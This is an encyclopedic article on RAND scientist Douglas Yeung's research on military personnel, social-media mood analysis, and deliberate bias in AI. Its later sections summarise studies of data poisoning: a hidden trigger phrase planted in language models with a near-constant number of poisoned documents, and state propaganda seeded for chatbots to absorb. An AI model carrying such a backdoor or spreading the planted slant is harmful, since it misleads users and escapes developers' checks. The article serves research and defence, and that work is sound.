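# Douglas Yeung, behavioral scientist at RAND: career and work on technology and bias in AI

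## Training, posts at RAND and the range of Yeung's research

Douglas Yeung is a behavioral scientist who has worked at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit in Santa Monica, California, that researches public policy. Behavioral scientists study how people think and act, mostly using psychological methods such as surveys, interviews and experiments. Yeung has applied these methods to public health and military personnel. He has also studied social media as evidence of public mood and written about bias in artificial intelligence, especially in face recognition.

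In October 2018, *Scientific American* published Yeung's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, an essay on deliberate bias in AI. The byline describes Yeung as a behavioral scientist at RAND and a faculty member at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. It lists no degrees or starting date, and it doesn't establish where Yeung works in 2026. In 2014, 2017 and 2020, RAND published reports co-written by Yeung, so the association lasted at least six years.

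Yeung's two titles in 2018, one in research and one on the faculty, were a common combination at RAND. Most teachers at its graduate school are RAND researchers, and many entries in *Our Experts*, the staff list of a single RAND research division, list both a research job and a professorship. Laura M. Bogart, for instance, is both a senior behavioral scientist and a professor of policy analysis. RAND founded the school in 1970, and it took the name RAND School of Public Policy in 2025. The school says it is the only graduate program in the United States based at a policy research organization. It has about 126 students and awards master's degrees in policy analysis, national security policy and technology policy, as well as a doctorate in policy analysis.

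### How RAND's projects work

RAND grew out of Project RAND, a partnership between the Douglas Aircraft Company and the US Air Force, and became a separate nonprofit in 1948. It had about 2,000 staff in 2024 and revenue of $556 million in 2025. In 2026 RAND had divisions for the Air Force, the Army, national security, homeland security and health, and another for education, employment and infrastructure. Much of their work begins when a sponsor, often a government department, pays RAND to study a question.

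*Information and Communication Technologies to Promote Social and Psychological Well-Being in the Air Force* (2014), which lists Yeung third of five authors, is a fair example of how RAND carries out research for a client. The Air Force was concerned about how social media, texting, video games and the internet might be affecting its members' well-being, and there was little research on the subject. The Air Force Office of the Surgeon General commissioned a study from Project AIR FORCE, the RAND division that serves as the Air Force's federally funded research and development center. Such a center is a privately run organization that the government supports over the long term, for analysis it would struggle to do in-house or buy piecemeal. The division's manpower, personnel and training program did the work. Laura L. Miller, Laurie T. Martin, Yeung and two colleagues surveyed Airmen in 2012,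 and RAND published the results in 2014 with recommendations to the Air Force. RAND peer-reviews its reports and prints a notice in them that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors.

So whoever needs an answer largely determines the subject, and the behavioral scientist supplies a way of getting it. Much of what makes a good questionnaire or focus group is the same for hospital patients and Army recruits. Yeung's list of subjects is not especially wide compared with that of Melissa Rowe, a senior behavioral scientist at RAND with a doctorate in clinical psychology. XPRIZE's profile *Melissa Rowe* lists interests ranging from behavioral health services and quality of care to school policy, workforce management and technology. Rowe also set up six "methods centers" at RAND that cut across the subject divisions, including one for causal inference,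 one for qualitative and mixed methods, and one for gaming.

Yeung's publications are not always a reliable record of Yeung's own opinions. In a report like the one for the Air Force, a sponsor helped set the questions and five people share the credit for the answers, so readers can't tell who argued for which recommendation. The essays in *Scientific American* are a better guide to what Yeung thinks, because Yeung wrote them for a general audience rather than a client. One of them, on wearable fitness devices, urged manufacturers to look for creative ways to build in other measures of health and well-being. It is a hopeful piece about personal data, in contrast to the darker essay on AI.

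### Public health and military personnel

Rankless' citation profile, *Douglas Yeung*, lists 36 papers and 429 citations. The largest topics are public health policy and education (seven papers), education and military integration (six), and disaster management and resilience (four); AI is not among them. The journals include *Emotion*, a psychology journal, and the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The counts depend on how the index sorts papers and whether it separates people with the same name, so the proportions matter more than the totals.

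Yeung's co-authors fit the same pattern. Rankless lists Anita Chandra, Joie Acosta, Lisa S. Meredith, Laurie T. Martin and Lori Uscher-Pines. WELL's *Anita Chandra*, a profile written when Chandra directed RAND's division on social and economic well-being, describes work on disaster response, preparedness for public health emergencies, child health, and the effects of military deployment on families. The last subject belongs to both public health and military personnel research, as does the 2012 survey of Airmen, which studied their mental health and the technology that might help or harm it.

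The survey had 3,479 respondents: 1,634 on active duty, 977 in the guard and 868 in the reserve. Miller, Martin, Yeung and their colleagues used standard weighting to make the sample resemble the population it came from. They asked which technologies people had used in the previous 30 days, for work and otherwise, and how people rated their own mental health. Other questions covered depressed mood in the past two weeks, loneliness, cyberbullying and problematic internet use. They also asked where Airmen looked for information about mental health and whether they would accept care online.

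The main finding was that frequent use of these technologies had little relation to how Airmen rated their mental health and none to depressed mood, which was uncommon. Most people who used the technologies to socialize were keeping up relationships they already had, and they reported more support from people they knew in person than from people they knew only online. However, use of particular technologies was associated with loneliness, a small minority seemed to be struggling with their internet use, and about a quarter of Airmen had had some exposure to cyberbullying in the past year. Fewer Airmen looked for information on mental health than on physical health, but Airmen were interested in technology as a supplement to meeting a mental health professional face to face.

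RAND at one point describes the result as frequent technology use having "little impact" on self-rated mental health, but a survey taken at a single time cannot quite establish that. It can show that heavy and light users gave similar answers, but not what would have happened to the heavy users had they logged off. Where there was a correlation, as with loneliness, the survey leaves open whether the technology made people lonely or lonely people turned to the technology. Some Airmen may also have been reluctant to report depression in a study for their own employer, which would make low mood look rarer than it was. The technologies have also changed since 2012. Still, the result is decent evidence against the cruder fear that time online was by itself a sign of trouble among Airmen.

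Yeung was first author of the study that best represents the personnel work, *Recruiting Policies and Practices for Women in the Military* (Yeung, Steiner et al., 2017). He and his colleagues studied how the armed services could attract more women in the years when ground combat jobs were opening to them. They held in-depth interviews and focus groups to learn what recent recruits thought of the change, and what recruits, recruiters and recruiting leaders thought would help.

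Many of the women in the focus groups preferred female recruiters and events held specifically for them, according to RAND's summary (2017). Many of the men said that the opening of combat jobs had not influenced them. Yeung and colleagues based their recommendations on the focus groups and the recruiters' accounts. RAND condenses these recommendations to three: setting aside money and staff for outreach to women, raising the proportion of recruiters who are women and making them more visible at recruiting events, and cutting the administrative burden on recruiters and recruits.

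Focus groups can reveal reasons that a survey designer would not have thought to list, but they don't reliably measure how common those reasons are. Every recruit in these groups had joined, so the groups missed any women who spoke to a male recruiter and walked away, and any men who lost interest because of the new policy. The women's preference for female recruiters is therefore suggestive, but it does not show how many more women would enlist if the services followed the advice. A service could test this by adding female recruiters at some stations and not at others, then comparing enlistments. Women are a minority in the armed services, and each one who moves to a recruiting station leaves a job elsewhere.

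### Machine learning, training data and bias

Yeung's later work also centers on people missing from a body of evidence. Most of the AI he has written about uses machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them by hand. In the most common form, developers gather many examples, called training data, each with the right answer attached. The program produces an answer for an example, and a procedure measures the error and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce it. After many thousands or millions of these corrections, the developers apply the program to new cases. Its rules for telling one face from another, or a promising applicant from a poor one, come from patterns in the training data, including patterns that nobody intended to put there.

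In the 2020 RAND report on machine learning in government, Yeung and their co-authors used "bias" to mean the inaccurate representation of a group of people based on characteristics such as demographic attributes. In ordinary speech the word means prejudice, and in statistics it means an error that is consistently in one direction. The report's definition doesn't depend on intent, so a team can build a biased system without any ill will. Somebody can also bias a system on purpose, which was the concern raised in the 2018 essay.

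Bias can arise without anyone wanting it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program sorts job applicants, and its developers train and test it on the records of 9,000 men and 1,000 women. It gives the right answer for 95 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women. That makes 450 errors among the men and 300 among the women, so the developers can truthfully report that the program is right 92.5 percent of the time, even though it fails six times as often for women as for men. The correction procedure does not help if it only reduces the total number of errors. Improving accuracy by one percentage point removes 90 errors for men but only ten for women, so where the two conflict, the procedure favors the men.

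This is a simple case of the interaction between training data and algorithms, which Boudreaux, Crosby and colleagues (2024) discussed in *How AI Exacerbates Bias and Inequity*, a RAND webinar whose credits include Chandra. The data included few women, and the procedure counted every error equally, so the shortage led to worse treatment of women. The developers can remedy this by collecting more records of women or by making the procedure count errors about women more heavily.

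Neither remedy helps much when the examples are labeled with the wrong answers. Imagine that a military service trained a program to pick candidates for ground combat jobs, using its own past selections as the right answers. The rules kept women out of those jobs for decades, so the records would include women the service had rejected but none it had accepted. The program could match those records perfectly by rejecting every woman, and more records from the same years would only reinforce the pattern. The developers would need a different measure of the right answer, such as training performance among people admitted under the new rules.

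## Social media as evidence of public mood and health

Six years before the essay on deliberate bias in AI, Yeung helped write a study that used Twitter to estimate the public mood in Iran. In June 2009, Iran's government declared that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had won re-election. Supporters of two defeated candidates, Mir-Hossein Mousavi and Mehdi Karroubi, did not believe it, and mass protests followed. Foreign governments wanted to know what Iranians thought, but pollsters get few honest answers where people can be arrested for their opinions. Twitter users could at least write under invented names.

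In *Using Social Media to Gauge Iranian Public Opinion and Mood* (2012), lead author Sara Beth Elson and her colleagues Yeung, Parisa Roshan, S. R. Bohandy and Alireza Nader analyzed more than 2.5 million tweets about the election from the nine months after it. Most of the tweets probably carried the hashtag #IranElection. The University of Notre Dame Australia, in *Notre Dame researchers challenge role of social media in Iran* (2012), cited the RAND report for a count of more than two million such tweets. Elson's team used the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) to analyze the tweets and compared changes in word use with political events. When planning the study, they chose the political topics and word categories and defined how they would interpret each category, which left less room to invent a meaning for the results afterward.

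### How LIWC scores a text

LIWC's 2007 version had a word list for each of about 80 categories, such as positive emotion, sadness, swearing and family. It checked every word of a text against the lists, then divided the number of matches in each category by the total number of words. The sentence "I am angry and afraid but we hope" has eight words. Two are negative, so it scores 25 percent for negative emotion, and "hope" gives it 12.5 percent for positive emotion. LIWC also counts pronouns such as "I" and "we," because people in physical or emotional pain tend to use "I" more often.

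Elson also used the program at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. In *A Mathematical Approach to Identifying and Forecasting Shifts in the Mood*, Servi and Elson described how LIWC's developers made the word lists. The developers proposed words for each category, three judges independently rated whether each word belonged, and the developers added or dropped words accordingly. Three new judges then repeated the exercise and agreed on 93 to 100 percent of their ratings. Agreement that "afraid" is a negative word doesn't establish that a person who types it is afraid. Better evidence comes from studies in which LIWC's scores matched people's own ratings of the emotion in the same texts.

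The program does not analyze grammar. "I am not angry or afraid" has six words and the same two matches, so it scores 33 percent, higher than the sentence whose writer was angry and afraid. "What a lovely, honest election" scores 40 percent for positive emotion if both adjectives are on the list, even when it is meant sarcastically. Servi and Elson acknowledged that LIWC ignores context, irony, sarcasm and metaphor. Irony is common among Iranians on Twitter. In *Content analysis of Persian/Farsi Tweets during COVID-19 pandemic in Iran using NLP*, Hosseini, Hosseini and Broniatowski (2020) studied more than 530,000 tweets and found that satire was the most common type, ahead of news.

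Such mistakes matter less when researchers compare weeks. If a tenth of all tweets are ironic every week, the error stays roughly constant, and a rise in negative words is still evidence of a change in mood. The comparison fails if people joke more in a bad week, which they may well do.

### Swearing before protests

Swear words tracked events best. Elson and colleagues found that swearing rose sharply in the days before particular protests, and in a heading they called it Twitter's "clearest indicator of mood and forecaster of action." They also reported that users at first swore more about Ahmadinejad than about Mousavi, but that this later reversed. Around the Quds Day protest of September 18, users wrote more negatively about the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, than about Ahmadinejad. They wrote more favorably about the opposition Green Movement than about the Revolutionary Guards or the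 Basij, a volunteer militia. Tweets about President Barack Obama contained less negative emotion than tweets about Iranian politicians, though the team interpreted the early swearing about Obama as frustration and a wish for American action.

The reversal over Mousavi is hard to interpret because a count of swear words doesn't show whom the writer is cursing. "The damn Basij attacked Mousavi again" would count as a tweet about Mousavi that contains swearing, although the writer supports him. More swearing could therefore mean that supporters had lost patience with him or that they were angrier on his behalf. Swearing also doesn't always express anger. Holgate, Cachola and colleagues, in *Why Swear?*, sorted the vulgar words in 7,800 tweets into six uses, including signaling group membership and keeping the tone informal. A team starting today would have little reason to rely on word lists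 alone, because a large language model can process the whole sentence, usually identify whom the writer is cursing, and often detect a joke.

Swear words are also rare enough that a few popular messages can distort the count. Researchers at Wright State University found that swear words made up 1.15 percent of words on Twitter, Time reported. At that rate, 10,000 tweets of 15 words each would contain 1,725 swear words. If 1,000 people then reposted one angry 15-word tweet containing two swear words, the rate would nearly double to 2.3 percent, though only one person wrote the tweet. Analysts can prevent this by removing reposts, but a repost is also some evidence that a person agrees with the message.

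### Who was tweeting

Few of the writers could have been in Iran. The software company Sysomos counted 19,235 Twitter users there in June 2009, or about one in every 3,700 Iranians, up from 8,654 in mid-May, according to The National's *How Twitter is being used in Iran*. Columbia Journalism Review noted that Sysomos's figures included thousands of foreigners who had switched their location to Tehran after the election. In The Irish Times' *The revolution was not tweeted*, a reporter who had met scores of protesters in three Iranian cities recalled only one who had ever used Twitter. Most had heard about rallies by word of mouth or landline.

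The prominent accounts were not necessarily run from Iran either. *There Was No Twitter Revolution Inside Iran* (Sides, 2010) quotes a writer who knew who ran three of them. One of these people was in the United States and another was in Turkey. Jarrad Goold, who studied the protests while at the University of Notre Dame Australia, concluded that the vast majority of the #IranElection tweets came from abroad.

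The language of the tweets suggests the same. *How I Stopped Worrying about the Twitter Archive* (2016) reports a search of early tweets that found 1,514 about the election using Persian queries and 1,758,216 outside the Persian-speaking part of Twitter. The gap was far smaller for the Green Movement, 4,597 against 6,045. Language is only a rough guide to location, since some Iranians tweet in English and many Persian speakers live abroad. Language also affects the word counts, because LIWC's standard dictionary is English. Any Persian tweets in the sample would have scored close to zero in every category, so a week with more of them would have looked calmer regardless of how their writers felt.

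People who tweet political hashtags also tend to have a political agenda, and *The Footprint of Campaign Strategies in Farsi Twitter* (2021) describes this pattern in a later presidential election. It is therefore unsurprising that the Green Movement fared better than the Basij. Some of the writers may also have been bots. In *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter*, Thieltges, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2018) examined about 900,000 tweets and traced negative sentiment in the debate to automated accounts. The 2012 report is therefore much better evidence about an international crowd following the protests, mostly in sympathy with them, than about Iranian public opinion.

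Later researchers found ways to reduce the problem. *For Women, Life, Freedom* (2023), a study of the protests after Mahsa Amini's death in custody, compared 21.3 million tweets that used Amini's name as a hashtag with a baseline of ordinary Persian tweets. The researchers built the baseline by collecting 6,000 tweets a day that contained any of five very common words. The hashtag tweets came from 655,303 accounts, or about 33 tweets each, so a count of tweets can overstate the number of people tweeting. The Stanford Iranian Studies Program drew a representative sample of ordinary active accounts and added nearly all those with many followers. It inferred from the hours at which people tweeted in Persian that an overwhelming majority were in Iran. Such data is harder to collect now because Twitter, since renamed X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023.

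### Forecasting protests

Twitter users outside Iran could still provide useful warning of protests if they picked up plans from inside the country. But several of the protests in the report fell on dates known in advance. July 9 was the anniversary of the 1999 student uprisings, and February 11 was that of the 1979 revolution. Quds Day and Ashura, a Shia day of mourning, are annual events. An analyst could have predicted unrest on those days from the dates alone, so the swear count is useful only if it improves on that prediction.

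Elson and colleagues also looked for the pattern after the protests had already happened. Suppose swearing surged before each of five protests, but also surged 20 times when no protest followed. In hindsight, the surges would seem to predict every protest, but an analyst who predicted a protest at every surge would be right one time in five. A fair test would set in advance how large a surge counts as a warning, apply that threshold to new tweets, and record false alarms as well as correct predictions.

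At MITRE, Servi and Elson tried the easier task of forecasting the words themselves, using swearing and sadness in tweets from 2011. Their algorithm divided the record into phases and fitted a straight line to each, choosing the breaks that minimized the total squared distance between the lines and the data. They then compared three forecasts for up to three weeks ahead. The first repeated the latest daily figure, the second extended the current line along its slope, and the third held the line's final value constant. The third had the smallest errors throughout, so assuming that a trend would stop worked better than assuming it would continue, though they had only months of data. They left open to what extent word counts could forecast riots or protests, and warned that a forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it.

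Calderon and colleagues, whose study appears in *A Survey on Computational Politics* (2019), found no correlation between negative tweets and street protests in Brazil after the football World Cup.

The team was fairly open about the Iran report's limits. In the preface, RAND called it an "initial case study" of a new method. The team devoted a section to linguistic indicators that had not worked as expected on Twitter, and advised using automated analysis alongside manual reading. They left validation to a second phase of research, with Iran's 2013 election in mind. Given these limits, "forecaster of action" was too strong a label for swearing, and the abstract's more cautious statement that the approach "appears to hold promise" was about right.

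### From politics to health

By 2018 Yeung was applying the idea to health in the United States, where researchers can check tweets against good surveys and medical records. RAND had built a text-analysis program, RAND-Lex, which picks out words that occur more often than a baseline would predict. RAND researchers used it to analyze tens of millions of American tweets and found that people talked more about being sick than about staying well, according to RAND's *Big Data, Big Questions* (2017).

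In *Social Media as a Catalyst for Policy Action and Social Change* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2018), Yeung argued that officials should use social media to complement surveys, largely because it is faster. Officials may wait months or years for data on a new policy's effects, while people post about their lives immediately. Chicago's health department, for instance, looked for cases of food poisoning by analyzing tweets. Yeung also suggested measuring a community's cohesion by how often its members write "we" and "our."

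Posts are informative in some settings but not in others. One team used the sentiment of reviews on RateMDs, a site for rating doctors, to model states' health statistics. Another found that the sentiment of tweets addressed to hospitals was unrelated to survey measures of the hospitals' care. Yeung's explanation is that reviewers have more reason to be accurate and specific, whereas people addressing a hospital directly may alter what they say. If so, a method that works on one site needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

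Location data could show officials where to send help in a disaster, or how many people use parks and gyms. But only a very small proportion of users share their location, and they may differ from everyone else. Yeung also proposed network analysis, the study of who is connected to whom. Social media could spread urgent news through a whole community, much as schools once used telephone trees, in which each parent called a few others. Yeung hoped that mapping these connections would also reveal people who are cut off from public services. That seems optimistic, because the most isolated people may have no account and so wouldn't appear on the map.

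Yeung's main example of machine learning is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches. It seemed at first to detect outbreaks earlier than the government's system, but a later analysis found that its predictive power had been significantly overstated. Yeung concluded that search data could still help when combined with other flu tracking.

### Missing people and privacy

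Yeung addressed unrepresentative samples more directly here than the abstract of the Iran report did. Boston's Street Bump app let residents report potholes by phone, and more reports came from wealthy areas, presumably because more people there had smartphones and cars. If the city had simply sent repair crews where the reports were, it would have widened the gap between streets in rich and poor areas. Social media users likewise tend to be younger, richer, better educated and more urban than the population. Yeung also saw an opportunity in this skew, because African Americans were overrepresented on Twitter, and the platform might reach people whom traditional methods miss.

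Researchers can sometimes correct a skewed sample by weighting it. For example, half the adults in a town might be under 40, compared with 90 percent of a platform's adult users there. If 60 percent of the younger users and 30 percent of the older ones write about stress, the raw figure is 57 percent. Weighting each age group by its share of the town's adults lowers it to 45 percent. This requires knowing users' ages, which tweets rarely reveal. Researchers must also assume that older people on the platform resemble older people who stay off it, and they cannot test that assumption by weighting.

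Yeung proposed checking social media measures against surveys, disease records and actual behavior. Where that isn't possible, he suggested, officials might use weak measures for exploration and monitoring but not for decisions such as allocating public money fairly. This rule is sensible, but the two uses are hard to separate. A health department that monitors tweets for food poisoning will send inspectors to the restaurants people tweet about, so restaurants whose customers don't tweet will get less attention.

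Yeung pointed out that social media users, unlike survey respondents, typically don't explicitly consent to how others use what they write. Companies hold most of the data and may share it, and analysts can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymous post or infer a medical condition. Others may then discriminate against that person, even if the inference is wrong. Yeung offered few remedies beyond further discussion. That is thin for an article that also suggested using image recognition on shared photos to detect child abuse and sexual assault, where a false alarm could lead to an investigation of an innocent family.

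A year earlier, Yeung and Astrid Stuth Cevallos, a policy analyst at RAND, had described one way around the sampling problem. In RAND's *Using Wearable Fitness Devices to Monitor More Than Just Fitness* (2017), first published by *Scientific American*, they observed that fitness trackers appealed to young, healthy and affluent buyers, who needed them least. They wanted devices designed for people with chronic illnesses, and wider measures of well-being that included air quality, green space and public art. Their best example was Air Louisville, a Kentucky program that gave residents free sensors for their asthma inhalers, so the data did not depend on who could afford one. The program had recorded when and where 1,100 people used their inhalers, 97,000 times in all, and the city could compare the results with traffic and pollution.

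They made a weaker case about Flint, Michigan, where they thought that trackers worn across the community might have revealed the contaminated water much earlier. Fitness trackers measured movement and heart rate, but detecting lead takes a chemical test. Researchers at Columbia University's INCITE were more cautious about wearables and considered step counts, minutes of exercise and total sleep the measures most likely to be reliable in the near term. They too recommended recruiting participants and sending them devices, since people who already own one don't represent the population. Undark's opinion article *Making Sense of Data From Wearable Health Trackers* (2026) argues that consumer devices for heart rate, glucose and sleep still need better validation before doctors can make good use of them.

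## The 2018 warning about deliberate bias in AI

In 2018, most debate about bias in AI concerned unintended harm, such as software that wrongly predicted that Black defendants would commit more crimes, or face recognition that worked poorly for women and people with darker skin. Boston's pothole app had also favored wealthy streets without anyone planning it. In the October 2018 essay *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, Yeung warned that an attacker could cause similar harm on purpose by hiding biased examples in a system's training data.

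Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for deliberately altering training data so that the resulting system behaves wrongly. Yeung acknowledged that the idea wasn't entirely new, since US intelligence officials had already warned that intruders might quietly change data. He was mainly worried about poisoning that makes a system unfair to a group of people, which is harder to notice than poisoning that makes it break down.

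### Who might do it, and why

Yeung first considered how companies might use biased AI deliberately. A US government study on big data and privacy had warned that biased algorithms could help hide discrimination in lending and hiring. A lender that wants to avoid Black customers can't openly ask about race, but it can use information that correlates with race, such as where people live or shop, and data brokers hold plenty of it. Yeung also imagined a company releasing biased data in the hope that competitors would train on it and damage their own products. That seems the least likely scenario, because the competitors would have to use a rival's data without testing it first.

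Hate groups and political organizations might use biased algorithms to exclude people by race, gender or religion, or to justify doing so. Yeung thought biased data could also influence how officials draw electoral districts. Foreign states might use such data to undermine trust in a government or to deepen political divisions, much as they reportedly did with inflammatory social media posts and advertisements.

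Yeung's essay treats all of these as one threat, but it matters who controls the system. A foreign state has to get its data into a system that somebody else runs, and the developer of that system has good reason to keep bad data out. An employer that wants to discriminate can build a biased system itself and has good reason to keep it biased, so only an outsider such as a regulator or a court is likely to stop the employer.

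### Why an attacker could deny it

Yeung thought such attacks could be "devastatingly simple and effective" because an attacker might not have to alter anything. Many systems already learn from biased data, so the attacker could keep using a dataset while knowing exactly how it was biased. If anyone complained, the attacker could call it a common, honest mistake. Attackers could also benefit from the publicity, because a scandal about bias would intensify existing arguments about diversity.

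An invented example shows how strong that defense can be. Suppose borrowers in two districts each repaid 80 percent of 1,000 loans, but the lender's records list 100 of the second district's repaid loans as defaults. Only 5 percent of the 2,000 records are wrong, but the second district's recorded repayment rate falls to 70 percent. The lender's computer program rejects applicants from any district with a rate below 75 percent, so it accepts everyone from the first district and nobody from the second.

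The branch's software may have counted late payments as defaults, a prejudiced manager may have marked borrowers down as defaulters years ago, or somebody may have changed the entries last week to hurt the district. The file would list the same 300 defaults in every case. An investigator couldn't tell from the file alone that anything was wrong, because some districts really do repay only 70 percent of their loans. The investigator would need bank statements to show which borrowers had paid, and a log of who had edited the records and when.

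The error also tends to last, because once the lender stops lending in the second district, it collects no new repayments there that could raise the recorded rate. If 1,000 more people apply, it will reject about 800 who would have repaid.

### The 2017 RAND report

Two of Yeung's colleagues at RAND, Osonde Osoba and William Welser, had described a similar loop in policing in *An Intelligence in Our Image* (2017). They simulated a program that directed police toward groups with more recorded crime. Two groups committed crimes at the same rate, but the police watched one more closely and so recorded more of its crimes. The program then directed the police to watch that group even more closely, though nobody in the simulation meant any harm. Osoba and Welser called a system's dependence on training data its "data diet."

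Osoba and Welser were mostly concerned with unintended bias, but they also considered malice. One of their examples was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter until users manipulated it into making offensive statements. They concluded that learning from input gives malicious users a way to attack. They also recounted the history of SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines sponsored. It listed American's flights on the first page even when other airlines had cheaper or more direct ones, a practice the airline's employees called "screen science." Antitrust proceedings eventually forced the company to make the system more transparent. SABRE is a real example of bias that served a company's interests, and a better one than any in Yeung's essay, although the bias was in the sorting rules and not in training data.

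The idea of using data to hide discrimination was older still. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that employers could search for innocent-looking traits that correlate with race or sex and then hire based on them. Yeung mainly added the argument that widespread accidental bias makes it easier for people who cause bias deliberately to deny that they meant to. Yeung also added foreign states and business rivals to a list of suspects that had included employers and pranksters.

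Barocas and Selbst thought deliberate bias deserved less attention than accidental bias. They argued that discrimination in hiring is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer has little to gain from a complex and costly disguise. Yeung's essay contains a partial reply, which is that the disguise costs almost nothing if an employer can keep using data it knows to be biased. The argument about employers also doesn't apply to a foreign state, which may want to cause division for its own sake. But Barocas and Selbst were probably right that deliberate bias is less common. Yeung offered scenarios but no measured cases, and an employer that knowingly keeps using biased data does roughly the same damage as the many that use it unknowingly.

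Yeung's claim that malicious intent would be hard to prove has better support. Osoba and Welser described *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a 1987 Supreme Court case about the death penalty in Georgia. A statistical study that considered about 230 variables had found a racial disparity of more than four to one in the odds of a death sentence in otherwise comparable cases. The court still upheld Warren McCleskey's sentence because the study did not prove deliberate bias in his case. In employment law, plaintiffs can sometimes win without proving intent, by showing that a practice harms one group more than others and isn't justified by the needs of the job.

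### Whether the remedies would stop an attacker

Yeung concluded that the motive might not matter. He argued that any bias is a flaw in systems that society relies on, so bias is a "systemic challenge" that requires broad solutions. The essay lists the usual proposals for addressing accidental bias: more diverse teams of developers, more varied training data, and transparency about how algorithms reach their results. It also mentions calls for oversight by legislators, and the unconscious bias training that technology companies were giving employees.

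The motive makes no difference to the rejected borrower, but it matters for prevention because an attacker will look for a way around the repair. In the loan example, a more diverse team might be quicker to ask why the program rejects a whole district, but it couldn't keep out someone with a stolen password. Transparency about the algorithm would reveal a sensible-looking cutoff of 75 percent. Unconscious bias training wouldn't stop someone who is introducing bias deliberately.

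More data would help if it came from a source the attacker couldn't reach. Another 9,000 correctly recorded loans from the second district, repaid at the same 80 percent rate, would raise the district's recorded repayment rate to 79 percent. But the attacker may be able to alter the new records too, and a developer who gathers data from more sources has more of them to protect.

Osoba and Welser's preferred remedy, auditing a system's results, is more useful here because it doesn't require guessing anyone's motive. An auditor would notice that the lender rejects everyone from one district. The lender could cite the false repayment rate in its defense, so the auditor would also have to check the records. In RAND's *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Accountable to Humans* (2018), published two months before Yeung's essay, Osoba proposed telling people when a machine has made a decision about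 them and letting them appeal to a human. A borrower could then use receipts to show that a recorded default was false, whatever had caused the error. Yeung's essay would have been stronger with remedies like these.

### Later evidence on data poisoning

Researchers have since confirmed in the laboratory that the attack Yeung described can work. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) added a small share of altered records to standard test datasets and made several kinds of model much less fair to one group, often with little loss of overall accuracy. One of their measures of unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favorable decisions, which runs from 0 to 1. The lender in the example above would score 1. They warned that such an attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors how the system treats the group. But they assumed the attacker could see the training data and add to it,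 which few outsiders can do at a bank.

Outsiders can more easily tamper with the training data of large language models, because developers train them on text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of several sizes on text that included a few altered documents. Planting a hidden fault took about the same number of altered documents at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Unlike in the loan example, the additional clean data didn't dilute the effect of the altered documents.

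In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the fault made a model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase, which is very different from making it biased against an ethnic group. Continued training on clean text weakened a similar fault. They did not test whether the faults would survive the safety training that developers normally do before release, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial product. Their results make Yeung's warning more plausible but do not show that anyone has done what he warned about.

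### State propaganda in chatbots

The closest real parallel to Yeung's scenario about foreign states is propaganda. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported six studies of how government control of the press affects what models learn. Models were more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That finding is only a correlation, but the team also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, and the models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese.

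Those tests date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later tested newer models and found that they completed phrases from state-coordinated media at substantially higher rates. The models have evidently learned these phrases, but they don't necessarily endorse them.

Models may be more exposed to state media in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduced a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur. Most governments presumably published such articles to persuade people, not to train chatbots, but a model can learn the slant anyway, which supports Yeung's view that motive may not matter. A state that did intend to influence models could easily defend itself by saying that publishing news is legal and that the developers chose to collect it.

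Russia appears to have gone further. In early 2025, the monitoring group NewsGuard reported that a Russian network called Pravda was deliberately filling the web with pro-Kremlin stories for language models to pick up, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). InternetUA also described a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organization under European Union sanctions. About one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, 31 percent repeated them without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent rebutted them. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT cites its sources openly and filters harmful content, and that it is working to detect covert influence campaigns.

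Some of this material reaches chatbots through web searches they run while answering, which isn't data poisoning because it doesn't change the training data. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested two models on subjects with little mainstream coverage, where a search finds few other sources. About 70 percent of each model's 128 answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. GDI chose subjects on which it expected problems, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. Removing propaganda from training data wouldn't fix this, but better rules about which sites a chatbot relies on might.

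*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers tried to counter deliberate manipulation by filtering Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argued that Russian web pages overrepresent the official view because Russian law punishes people who contradict the state on subjects such as LGBT rights. Filtering might correct the imbalance, but it requires developers to decide what counts as propaganda.

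### The dispute over "ideological bias"

That kind of decision has become a political issue in the United States. A January 2025 executive order from President Donald Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." According to Smith's *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (2025), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then told scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute to prioritize reducing ideological bias. NIST also removed "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of them. Here, bias means a political slant, which a developer may cause by adjusting a model to promote a social goal.

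The concern has some basis. Osoba and Welser warned in 2017 that methods for enforcing fairness often sacrifice some predictive power. A government may also reasonably object if a company builds its own politics into a product that millions of people consult. Yeung, too, worried about people using algorithms to advance ideological agendas, although the examples in his essay were hate groups and advocacy organizations, not developers trying to correct a bias.

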